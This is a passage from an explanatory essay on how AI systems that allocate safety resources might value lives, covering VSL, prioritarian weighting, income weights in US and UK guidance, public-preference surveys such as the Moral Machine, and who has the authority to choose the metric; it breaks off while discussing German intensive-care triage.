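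EPA's tighter 2024 limit on fine particles in outdoor air is still in force. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused the agency's request to throw it out (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*). EPA also still leaves out the money value. It has issued a correction to the turbine rule, but *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (EPA, 2026) describes the correction as fixing technical and typographical errors. A legal challenge may be difficult. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of EPA's air office, told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that courts haven't said exactly how (Bracewell, 2026).

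A designer who can't confidently put a money value on a harm can still include it by using a range of values, or by having the system report how large the harm would have to be to change its choice. For the turbine rule, the harm would have to be about six deaths, using the largest saving and the transport department's value of $13.7 million per death in 2024 dollars. An official can then judge whether that many deaths are plausible.

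### When an AI system needs a money value

A system that ranks patients for a donated liver doesn't need a value of a statistical life (VSL), because it compares one patient's survival with another's. A system that divides a fixed safety budget doesn't need one either if its only goal is to prevent deaths. It can fund the projects that avert the most deaths per dollar until the money runs out. If it also has to prevent injuries, it needs a figure for how many injuries are as bad as one death, but it doesn't need a dollar value for either.

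An AI system does need a money value for mortality risk, or something equivalent, to advise on how large the budget should be. So does any system that trades safety against cost, speed or comfort. In the earlier example of a car overtaking a cyclist, a closer pass saves the passenger five seconds and adds a one-in-a-billion risk of killing the cyclist. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the five seconds are worth 2.8 cents. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the added risk costs 1.4 cents, so the car should make the closer pass. It should hang back only if the VSL is above about $28 million.

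Designing a car to always hang back in this case implies a value of at least $28 million per statistical life, if the designers' other numbers are right. A later section covers the mobility costs that vehicle planners use for such choices. Even using a published VSL doesn't settle whether the trade is fair, because VSL comes from people who pay to reduce their own risk or accept money to bear it. Here, the passenger saves the time, while the cyclist bears the risk without being paid.

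## Weighting outcomes by how well off people are

A value of a statistical life (VSL) that rises with income gives poor people's safety less weight, and QALYs can do the same to disabled people's lives. Prioritarianism instead gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. To build it into a system, a designer has to decide what makes someone worse off and how much extra weight to give benefits to worse-off people.

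### From well-being to a score

The designer estimates how much well-being each person will have had over their whole life under each option, transforms each total with a function *g*, and adds up the results:

**W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)**

The function rises more and more slowly, so a given gain adds more to the score when it goes to someone who has had less. The usual choice is

**g(u) = u^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)**

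or the natural logarithm, ln *u*, when γ is 1. The parameter γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. If one person has half as much well-being as another, a small gain to them counts 2^γ times as much. That is no extra weight when γ is 0, which makes the formula plain utilitarianism, twice the weight when γ is 1, and four times when γ is 2. The square-root formula for fair innings ranks options just as a γ of ½ does.

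Prioritarianism differs from requiring equal outcomes. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that the fairness constraints common in machine learning can equalise benefits but can't represent the total benefit. A hospital could satisfy such a constraint by treating its healthier patients worse. This would always lower a prioritarian score, because everyone's well-being counts towards it.

### The three programmes under different values of γ

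For the three safety programmes, suppose the designer measures well-being in lifetime QALYs. Someone in the disabled group who dies at 45 has had 45 × 0.6 = 27 QALYs, and would have had 48 if they had lived to 80.

| Group | Lifetime QALYs if they die | Lifetime QALYs if saved | Score at γ = 0 | Score at γ = 1 | Score at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 75 | 85 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.016 |
| Younger | 35 | 80 | 225 | 4.13 | 0.080 |
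| Disabled | 27 | 48 | 126 | 3.45 | 0.097 |

When γ is 2, *g*(*u*) is −1/*u*, so saving one disabled person adds 1/27 − 1/48 = 0.0162, and saving six adds 0.097. Scores are comparable only within a column. The younger group comes first until γ reaches about 1.5, after which the disabled group does. A system with γ = 2 would give up 99 QALYs to help people who have had less.

The disabled group's first place depends on the claim that its members are worse off than other people, which many disabled people reject. If the designer accepted their objection and used a health score of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the group's score at a γ of 2 would fall to 0.065, and it would lose its priority to the younger group. To come first, it needs a health score below about 0.73.

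When γ is 1, the health score does not affect priority. A lifelong score of 0.6 reduces what someone would gain and what they have already had in the same proportion, and the logarithm depends only on the ratio between them. When γ is below 1, people disabled from birth get lower priority than non-disabled people of the same age, and when γ is above 1, they get higher priority.

None of this helps the woman in Harris's example of double jeopardy, whose accident came after years of good health. If she is 45, she has had 45 QALYs, the same as someone her age who has never been disabled, but she would gain fewer from being saved, so her priority is lower whatever the value of γ.

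### Maximin and Nash welfare

Maximin, which economists associate with Rawls, ranks options by the well-being of whoever is worst off. Prioritarian rankings approach it as γ becomes very large. Maximin often ranks options as equal. Unless the disabled group's programme prevents every death in that group, somebody will die with 27 lifetime QALYs whichever programme the system funds. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and so on upwards. Leximin ranks the disabled group's programme higher because fewer people would die with only 27 QALYs.

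Some rules are less extreme than maximin. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), which concerns health spending, describes a planner who looks at the well-being of someone at a chosen point in the distribution, such as the tenth percentile. Choosing a lower point reflects greater aversion to inequality, with maximin as the extreme case. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), on triage, includes a rule that follows maximin until everybody reaches a threshold and then simply adds up well-being.

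Nash welfare multiplies people's well-being together instead of adding it. It ranks options exactly as a γ of 1 does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If one person's well-being is zero, the product is zero, so analysts have to keep every figure above zero.

### How these formulas compare with VSL

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, examined whether social welfare functions share VSL's tendency to favour richer people. In their model, each person has wealth *c* and a probability *p* of surviving the year. Well-being is *u*(*c*) for someone who lives and *v*(*c*) for someone who dies, since people may care about what they leave to their heirs. A small increase in one person's chance of survival then has these values:

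- VSL: (u − v) ÷ (p × u′ + (1 − p) × v′)
- Utilitarian: u − v
- Ex post prioritarian: g(u) − g(v)
- Ex ante prioritarian: g′(U) × (u − v)

Here *u*′ and *v*′ are the benefit of one more dollar if the person lives and if they die, *U* is the person's expected well-being, and *g*′ is the slope of *g* at *U*. VSL favours richer people both because, in the model, they lose more well-being by dying and because a dollar benefits them less. The utilitarian formula doesn't divide by the benefit of a dollar, so it favours them only for the first reason.

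Suppose one person has four times another's wealth, both have the same chance of survival, well-being is the square root of wealth, and death counts as zero well-being.

| Method | Value of the richer person's risk reduction (poorer person's = 1) | Higher value for people already in more danger? |
|---|---|---|
| VSL | 4 | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 2 | No |
| Ex post prioritarian, γ = ½ | 1.41 | No |
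| Ex ante prioritarian, γ = ½ | 1.41 | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarian, γ = 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarian, γ = 2 | 0.5 | Yes |

A prioritarian formula can still assign a higher value to a rich person's safety than to a poor person's. If death counts as zero, the ex post version always does, because everyone who dies ends up equally badly off and the richer person has a better life to go on with. But the result changes if dying leaves someone with a fixed fraction of the well-being they would have had. Adler and colleagues note that the ex post version then treats rich and poor alike when γ is 1, and it favours the poor in their other example, where γ is 2. A lifetime measure works in much the same way, since a person who dies at 45 has still had 45 years of life.

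VSL also rises with the danger a person already faces. Someone who will probably die anyway has less use for their money, so they will pay more for the same improvement in their chances. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Ex ante prioritarianism also gives more weight to people in greater danger, but because their prospects are worse. In the example with a γ of 1, someone with a 50% chance of survival gets twice the weight of someone almost certain to survive. Both methods would therefore favour Goodall's trapped miners over the same number of statistical lives, while the utilitarian and ex post prioritarian formulas would not.

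### Judging well-being before or after the risk

The ex ante version transforms each person's expected well-being. The ex post version transforms the well-being each person might end up with, then averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose two patients would have 45 lifetime QALYs each under one policy, while under another a coin toss would decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 20. With a γ of 1, the ex ante version ranks the coin toss higher because each patient's expected total is 50, even though one of them is certain to end up with only 20.

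Under the ex post version, 45 for each is better, since ln 45 + ln 45 is 7.61 and ln 80 + ln 20 is 7.38. That seems reasonable for two people. But the ex post version would also deny the gamble to a single patient who wanted it and whose choice affected nobody else, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle behind Harsanyi's theorem. A designer who uses a prioritarian formula has to accept one of these results.

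The choice can change which of the three programmes comes first. The earlier scores are ex post, so they treat someone who would die at 35 as badly off. Ex ante, a 35-year-old with a small risk of death can expect nearly 80 QALYs, while someone in the disabled group can expect only about 48. Ex ante scoring therefore puts the disabled group first once γ passes about 1.1, instead of 1.5. With a γ of 1.3, two systems with the same forecasts could fund different programmes if one scored ex ante and the other ex post.

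Another version transforms the total well-being of society in each possible outcome, which makes it matter whether people die together. In an example by Adler and colleagues, a policy saves Joe from a 25% risk of death. With a logarithmic transformation, the policy is worth 58% more if Jane and Sally would die in the same circumstances than if they would survive. VSL gives the same figure either way. The difference could matter for driverless cars, because one software fault might kill many people at once. However, Adler and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can both give extra weight to avoiding catastrophes and favor evening out people's risks.

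### Income weights

Instead of calculating lifetime well-being, analysts can use the simpler method of taking an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and multiplying each group's gains and losses in money by a weight that falls as income rises. Adler and colleagues note that suitable weights can make the analysis imitate a social welfare function.

If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ income. A dollar does three times as much good for someone on $40,000 as for someone on $120,000. If VSL is also proportional to income, the two effects cancel. Multiplying deaths averted by relative VSL and by the weight gives:

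- Older: 10 × 1 × 1 = 10
- Younger: 5 × 3 × ⅓ = 5
- Disabled: 6 × ½ × 2 = 6

These are the scores from counting lives. Even a utilitarian, who gives no priority to the worse off, would want the weights, because a dollar matters less to a rich person. A prioritarian would raise the weights for poorer people further.

If an analyst applied the weights to a VSL that was the same for everyone, the disabled group would score 6 × 2 = 12 and move into first place, ahead of the older group's 10. But a uniform VSL already values poor people's safety above what they could afford to pay, so adding income weights makes the same correction twice.

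### Weights in American and British guidance

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies the option of weighting costs and benefits by income. Its revised Circular A-4, the main federal guidance on analysing regulations, set the weight at

**weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.4**

Households on a third of the median income got a weight of 4.7, and households on five times the median got about 0.1. The circular told agencies not to apply the weights to deaths valued at a uniform VSL, because it assumed that using a uniform VSL was already an equivalent correction.

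The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the method by arguing that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. Its author worked at the Food and Drug Administration on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, in 2024.

In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, Viscusi opposes the weights, partly because they can justify wasteful spending. With a weight of 4.7, an agency could justify spending $100,000 to save a $25,000 house from flooding, even though the owner would rather have $50,000 in cash. This is a good argument for giving cash where that is possible, but an agency that builds flood defences usually can't. Viscusi also disputes the assumption about VSL, because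 the evidence suggests that VSL rises less steeply with income than the exponent of 1.4 implies. If so, a uniform VSL gives poorer people less extra weight than the circular's formula would.

The weights were available for less than a year. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced a companion circular that contained the same formula with a version from 1992. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, had warned in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) that parts of the draft seemed "designed to steer analytical results to support this administration's policy preferences". Dudley thought this would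 make the guidance less likely to outlast a change of government.

*The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British guidance on appraising public spending, still includes income weights. It uses the same kind of formula with an exponent of 1.3, after adjusting incomes for household size. Officials must present unweighted results beside the weighted ones, so ministers can see how much of a programme's advantage comes from the weights. The formula applies to changes in income. For deaths, the guide uses an average value, which it says is not meant for emergencies or rescues.

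The exponent is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for nearly the same quantity, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. For a group on half the median income, exponents of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 give weights of 2, 2.5 and 2.8.

### Choosing γ and measuring well-being

Researchers can look for evidence of how much good an extra dollar does, but how much priority the worse off should get is a moral question, and there is no agreed value of γ. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK how much priority they would give the worse off, using life satisfaction as the measure of well-being. The median value of γ was 0.48, close to the square-root formula. The median respondent valued a one-unit improvement for the least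 satisfied people about twice as much as the same improvement for the most satisfied.

With that value, the younger group's programme would come first. But a point of life satisfaction is not the same as a QALY, and someone might reasonably give stronger priority to people who will die young than to people who are unhappy this year.

An agency may not need an exact figure for γ. As with the harm from turbine emissions, it can work out the value at which its choice would change, which *The Green Book 2026* calls a switching value. For the three programmes, the switching value under the ex post version is a γ of about 1.5, so officials would only have to decide whether their priority for the worse off was stronger or weaker than that.

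Comparing people's well-being is a more serious problem. A utilitarian needs to compare only gains, but a prioritarian must also know how well off each person is in total, which depends on where the scale starts. Adding 20 to everyone's lifetime total changes no one's gain, so it makes no difference when γ is 0. When γ is 2, it puts the younger group ahead of the disabled group, by 0.041 to 0.039. QALYs have a conventional zero, but they measure only health, so someone who has spent forty healthy years in poverty or in prison would count as well off.

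A fuller measure of how well off people are would need much more personal data. A hospital's system might ask about each patient's income, work, family life and health since birth. Many patients wouldn't want to share this, and some would exaggerate their hardships to get higher priority. Current income is easier to check but can mislead, since a medical student may be poor now but have excellent prospects.

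Using a group's median income, as the British formula does, avoids most of the intrusion, but it gives a rich person in a poor district the same weight as their neighbours. Even for groups, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) finds modelling and data problems that agencies would have to solve. Group weights seem acceptable for a safety budget that covers thousands of people, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two patients.

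### Helping those at highest risk or those who gain most

Many agencies use a shortcut that needs less data, which is to predict who will do worst without help and help those people first. This resembles prioritarianism but ignores how much good the help will do. Suppose a treatment would reduce Rosa's risk of death from 90% to 85% and Sam's from 40% to 10%. Ranking by risk puts Rosa first. A prioritarian formula would put her first only if the same benefit counted more than six times as much when it went to her.

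Ranking by risk can even favour people whom a prioritarian formula puts last. If the older group faces the greatest danger of the three, a system that ranked by risk would fund that group's programme, although its members have already had the longest lives.

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) tested the shortcut on data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. For each trial, they compared helping the people with the worst predicted outcomes with helping those with the largest predicted benefit.

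In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the link was weak, and in the job-training trial there was almost none. Choosing people by risk tended to do a little better than choosing them at random, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Benefits were hard to predict from the information available, so at first choosing by benefit was clearly better than choosing by risk only for the school classes. The researchers then simulated a far more accurate model by giving it the trial outcomes in advance. With this model and unbiased data, choosing by benefit produced significantly more total welfare than choosing by risk in all five trials.

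This advantage mostly held when the researchers gave extra weight to people at high risk, including when someone at the 75th percentile of risk counted twice as much as someone at the 25th. Under Nash welfare, it disappeared only in the Indian trial, after the researchers deliberately biased much of the data. Where choosing by benefit worked, the higher-risk person usually had to count at least 4.5 times as much before choosing by risk did better. If that person had half as much well-being as the other, a weight of 4.5 would correspond to a γ of about 2.2.

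None of these trials was about preventing deaths, so the ratio may be quite different for liver transplants or road safety. Still, the results weaken the usual defence of ranking by risk, which is that it helps the people who need help most. An agency that can predict benefits well would need to give very strong priority to the worse off to justify ranking by risk. The practice is easier to defend when benefits can't be predicted, though the agency should reconsider once it has more data. Sharma and Wilder accept that someone might favour the most vulnerable for reasons that don't depend on outcomes, such as a belief that a person in great danger has a claim to help even when the help is unlikely to work.

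## What the public prefers in surveys and experiments

One way to decide how strongly to favour the worse off, and whether to count lives or years, is to ask the people who will bear the risks and pay to reduce them, because no calculation can settle these questions. Surveys suggest that most people care about both the number of lives and the number of years saved. Many also care about things that none of the metrics include, such as whether a patient has a job.

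### One younger person or several older ones

*Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) reports a person trade-off experiment run in 12 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers also describe it in *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, published by Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. More than 14,000 people chose whether to give a hypothetical life-saving vaccine to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left to live or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years left each. The researchers varied the number of 75-year-olds to estimate how many each respondent treated as equal to one 55-year-old.

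The table compares the results with the rates that some of the metrics imply.

| Rule or result | 75-year-olds equal to one 55-year-old |
|---|---|
| Counting lives | 1 |
| Counting life-years | 3 |
| Counting life-years, discounted at 3% | 2.3 |
| Square-root formula for fair innings | 3.2 |
| Average answer across countries | About 2.5 |
| Average when both people had the same employment status | Just over 2 |
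| Average when only the 55-year-old worked | More than 3 |

About two-thirds of respondents chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. The average rate varied between countries and was below 3 in most of them. The researchers conclude that public preferences lie between treating all lives as equal and maximising life-years.

However, the figure of 3 leaves out the discounting that most analysts apply. At a discount rate of 2%, the life-year rule gives an exchange rate of 2.5, so the average answer is weak evidence against the rule as agencies usually apply it. It is better evidence against counting lives and against a strong version of the fair innings argument, which would give an exchange rate above 3.

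The effect of employment is harder to fit to any metric. When only the older person worked, many respondents preferred to save that person, even though doing so lost 20 years of life. Gavi suggests that people were thinking about contribution, need or fairness. A designer who put the average rate of 2.5 into a system would include some of this preference for workers without saying so.

### Children and adults with the same gain

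The 55-year-old in that experiment was younger and also had more to gain. Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*, separated age from the size of the benefit by giving every patient the same benefit. They asked 2,098 Australians aged 16 and over to choose between treating 100 young patients and 100 adults aged 40 or 55. They then shrank the group each respondent preferred until the two programmes seemed equally good. If treating 80 children seems as good as treating 100 adults, a child's gain has a weight of 1.25 relative to an adult's.

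For patients aged 4 to 24, the average weights were mostly between 1 and 1.3. One-month-old babies and two-year-olds got less weight than adults when the benefit was a few more years of life, but more when it was pain relief. The fair innings argument implies the opposite for life extension, since a baby has had the shortest life. The result also differs from Mortimer and Segal's earlier Australian survey, in which programmes for young children had the highest priority.

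These averages combine sharply different views. When the benefit was two more years of life and respondents could decline to choose, 45% preferred the younger group, 28% preferred the older one and 27% had no preference. Some people would still treat their preferred group if it had only one patient and the other had 100. A weight of 1.1 or 1.2 is a compromise between these views, and few respondents may hold it themselves.

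### Who gets the ventilator

*Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) gave 763 people in the UK a series of cases in which two patients needed the only ventilator. Respondents could pick a patient or toss a coin. When the age gap was large, between 71% and 79% chose the younger patient, even though both had the same life expectancy and chance of survival. When the patients were aged 72 and 71, 65% tossed a coin. About half did so when the chances of survival were 51% and 49%. Many people therefore seem to think a lottery is fairest when claims are nearly equal.

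Respondents disagreed much more about disability. In three of the four cases, about 40% would toss a coin, and about as many would treat the patient with less disability or none. Tossing a coin fits equal-value life-years, and choosing the less disabled patient fits QALYs, so each measure had substantial support. In the fourth case, 74% chose a patient with no disability over one with a profound learning disability.

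Respondents also favoured people others depend on. Four in five chose a patient with three young children over one with no dependents, and 63% chose a healthcare worker over someone who worked from home in a non-essential job.

The survey shows which patients people prefer but not how strongly they prefer them. If everybody thought a younger patient's claim was 1% stronger, everybody might choose the younger patient, and the result would look like an overwhelming preference. The UK majorities are therefore compatible with the small Australian weights. A model trained on paired choices could wrongly treat wide agreement as strong preference.

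### Years of life and years in poverty

An agency that weighs safety against people's living standards needs a different exchange rate. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, estimated one from surveys of 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the UK and the US. They asked respondents to imagine a drug that would lengthen their life but cost so much that their household would live in poverty from then on. In another version, the drug halved the household's income. They varied how long respondents would live with and without the drug.

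The researchers used the answers to estimate θ (theta), the share of a year's well-being that someone loses by being poor. Losing one year of life is then as bad as spending 1/θ years in poverty. They put θ between 0.5 and 1, so a lost year of life is as bad as one to two years in poverty. Their central estimate of 0.75 gives 1.33 years. At that value, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of an ordinary year, so someone with ten years left should want the drug only if it added at least 30 more.

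The estimates changed little when the researchers showed pictures of what poverty would mean, asked about another person instead of the respondent, or left out people whose answers were inconsistent. But they still vary enough to affect whether a policy is worth having. Suppose a safety regulation saves 1,000 years of life but raises prices enough to put 1,500 people in poverty for a year. The regulation does more harm than good if losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty, but more good than harm if it is as bad as spending two.

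This method avoids putting a price on life, which many people find offensive, and it can partly account for who bears the cost. But it counts people as either poor or not poor, so it ignores a loss of income that leaves someone just above the poverty line. Using θ as a health score would also be dangerous, because a system that gave a poor patient's year of life a quarter of the weight of anyone else's would repeat the double jeopardy problem. Decerf and colleagues avoid this by counting every lost year of life equally.

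### The Moral Machine and its critics

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known survey of what people want from driverless cars, is now mainly of historical interest. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through an online game. In each scenario, a driverless car's brakes had failed, and the player chose who would die by deciding whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Each session had 13 scenarios. Across all sessions, the scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

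The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared. Participants most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. Participants had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in Latin America.

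The year before Awad and colleagues published their study, a German government commission had ruled out distinctions based on age and other personal features. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash if a self-driving car sacrificed children, though they did not say that governments had to follow public opinion on this.

Players of the Moral Machine had no way to say that age or sex shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this explained the results. Some of their British and American respondents had to choose which group a car should save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only things like the number of people at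 risk to one that also considered who they were.

The Moral Machine's creators replied that Bigman and Gray's wording had made equality more attractive, because two of the options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They noted that it would be just as accurate to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral wording, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high for sex, at 92.6%, and for social status, at 84.7%.

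The creators also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who used sliders to state their preferences directly, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most still favoured the young. On social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, although the same players' choices in the game had favoured high-status characters. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced their answers.

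If the aim is to follow public opinion, a car's decisions should therefore ignore sex and status. The evidence on age is mixed, perhaps partly because people answer questions about particular victims differently from questions about rules. In the Australian study, too, more than 46% of trade-off answers conflicted with what the respondent had said about the general principle, and 55% of respondents thought age should make no difference to priority for life-extending care. Since a designer is writing a rule, answers about rules seem more relevant, but only if people understand the rule's consequences. Someone who supports equal treatment in the abstract may not have considered that it could mean saving a person of 90 instead of a child of five.

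Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, raises the more basic objection that the game's outcomes are certain, while real driving involves risk. People's preferences about certain deaths may not carry over to small probabilities. A player who would always save the child over the adult has not said how much closer a car should pass an adult cyclist to stay further from a child on the pavement.

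### Why people's answers change

Small changes in wording can change which moral rule people apply. *How Do People Value Life?* describes an experiment in which people rated policies for allocating vaccines in a flu epidemic. When the researchers described the policies in terms of lives saved, people judged them by the years of life gained. When they described them in terms of lives lost, people considered how long the beneficiaries had already lived, and gave priority to the young.

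The two rules often agree, but not always. Suppose a vaccine could go to a healthy 60-year-old with 25 years left or to a 40-year-old whose illness leaves only 15. People would tend to favour the 60-year-old if the question were about lives saved, and the 40-year-old if it were about lives lost. The writer's choice of wording could therefore influence which rule an AI system follows.

Answers can also change when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated some pairs, changing only the order of the information. In the larger of two studies, respondents gave the same answer on easy cases at least 99% of the time. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they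 found the choice difficult.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers on average. They also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less when more time separated the sessions. Some participants seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been bored.

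Random changes in people's answers can make a preference look weaker than it is, even in a large survey. Suppose 70% of people favour patient A, but everyone gives the opposite of their real answer 15% of the time. The survey would then show only 64% in favour of A. A would still have the majority, but a system that learned weights from the answers would set them too low. Asking some questions twice would show how large this error is.

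But a changed answer is not always an error. When asked for their reasons, some people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a kidney patient's dependents should matter. Their second answers probably reflect their beliefs better, and a quick online survey would have recorded only their first ones.

### Whether policy should follow the public

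The practical argument for following public opinion is that people can refuse to cooperate. Awad and colleagues point out that an ethical rule for driverless cars would be useless if it put people off using them. Gavi makes a similar point about health services, which depend on trust. A democratic argument is that the public pays for safety programmes and lives with the results. Filippin and Mantovani (2025), who studied the trade-off between public health and the economy during the pandemic, add that politicians who ignore citizens' preferences may find it harder to explain their decisions.

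These arguments give governments a reason to find out what the public thinks, and to explain their decisions when they depart from it. They don't show that the majority is right. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the public may misunderstand the facts, or support using a factor despite strong ethical reasons to leave it out. Lundgren says that a majority's preference for racist policies should arguably give no guidance.

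Several of the survey results raise this problem. A preference for people with jobs disadvantages anyone who is retired, caring for a relative or too disabled to work. The 74% who would pass over a patient with a profound learning disability favour a choice that US hospitals probably couldn't make under the 2024 rule on disability discrimination. In the UK survey's one case about race, 66% chose a coin toss, 18% chose the white British patient and 16% chose the Black Caribbean patient. The preferences for each patient nearly balanced out, but they might not in a more prejudiced population.

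An average also depends on who answers. In the Australian study, parents of young children were more likely to favour the younger patients, and people aged 45 and over were about a third as likely to do so as those aged 16 to 24. A system that followed the average would shift its weights towards the old as the population aged, even if nobody changed their mind. People with rare disabilities would have almost no influence on the average, however badly the system treated them.

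The public may also be too divided for any rule to satisfy it. In *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, Awad, Bago and colleagues (2022) compared support for triage based on patients' prognosis, age, quality of life or work in health care with support for no triage, meaning treating whoever came first or choosing at random. They found that citizens in 20 countries were polarised. A government can still follow the majority, but it can't claim that its rule expresses a shared public view.

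### Filtering preferences before using them

A compromise is to exclude preferences that seem mistaken or unfair and use the rest. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should reflect changes of mind that come from thought and experience, but not those that come from tiredness or inattention. Researchers can't tell from choices alone why people changed their minds, so they would also have to ask for reasons.

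Asking respondents for their reasons can also reveal factual misunderstandings. In the Australian study, 65% of respondents agreed that they had considered how illness would affect a child's future health, although the researchers had said that the benefits to children and adults were identical. These respondents may have given extra weight to a benefit the question excluded. If an AI system already counted that benefit in its forecasts, using their answers as weights would count it twice.

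Researchers can also check whether people would accept their own choices as a general rule. Moral Machine players favored high-status people, but that preference fails the check because most players rejected it when they could say so directly. Another method is to put people behind a veil of ignorance. Wilkinson and colleagues asked respondents what policy they would want if a relative were going to need a ventilator but might have either the better or the worse chance of survival. Ninety percent chose to treat the patient with the better chance, and there is a good case for letting that preference influence policy.

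Some preferences would pass all of these tests and still be unjust. A person could sincerely and consistently believe that disabled people's lives are worth less. Excluding that view requires a moral or legal judgement that a survey can't provide, and some cases will be hard to judge. For example, giving priority to a nurse who will soon be saving other patients is easier to defend than giving it to anyone with a job, but respondents in both surveys might give the same reason, contribution to society.

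Filtering the survey results can change which programme a system funds. Suppose a designer wants the value of saving someone to rise with the years they have left, but less than proportionally, and uses the 12-country results to decide how much less. With the overall average, 30 years count 2.5 times as much as ten, which means raising the number of years to the power of 0.83. The younger group's programme then scores 120, the disabled group's 116 and the older group's 68. The designer could instead remove the effect of employment by using the rate for people with the same employment status, which is "just over two". If that means 2.1, the power is 0.68 and the disabled group's programme beats the younger group's by 66 to 65. These two programmes swap places at a rate of about 2.2.

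A designer could keep adding filters until the public seemed to agree with the designer. Publishing the filters before collecting any answers would make this harder. So would reporting the unfiltered results next to the filtered ones, as British officials must do with income weights. Neither measure would settle who should choose the filters, which could be a company, a government agency or a panel of citizens.

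## Who has the authority to choose the metric

Reasonable people disagree about which metric to use, and the choice affects which safety programmes get funded, so whoever picks the metric for an AI system decides whose risk it will reduce. Expertise alone doesn't give anyone that authority. A cardiologist may be the best person to predict how long a patient will live, but has no special right to decide what those years are worth compared with someone else's.

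| Who chooses | Source of authority | What they know | What may distort the choice | How people they harm can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature or regulator | Elections, or powers that elected bodies delegate | Law and budgets, but less about medicine or software | Lobbying, and the small number of votes a minority has | Voting, consultations, courts |
| Professional body | Expertise | Which patients benefit from treatment | Members' wish for freedom and legal protection | Mostly by persuading a court or the body itself |
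| Hospital or firm using the system | Responsibility for its patients or customers | Local conditions | Costs, profits and fear of lawsuits | Complaints and lawsuits, usually after the harm |
| AI developer | Ownership of the product | How the system behaves | Sales and reputation | Very few ways, unless they are customers |
| Individual user | Control over their own life | Their own preferences | Self-interest | Lawsuits after the harm |
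| Citizens' panel | Resemblance to the public | Everyday life, and what experts tell it | The organisers' choice of questions and experts | Only through the body it advises |

Legislatures have the strongest claim on paper, but Germany's attempt to legislate for intensive care shows how hard it can be to use.

### Intensive care in Germany

When Covid-19 reached Germany, no law governed who should get the last intensive care bed. DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine, issued recommendations in March 2020 after consulting seven other medical associations. Doctors were to favour patients who were more likely to survive with treatment, and could count other serious illnesses and "frailty" as signs of poor prospects. Eight disabled people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had left them unprotected. They argued that only an act of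 parliament would give the people affected any influence over the criteria.

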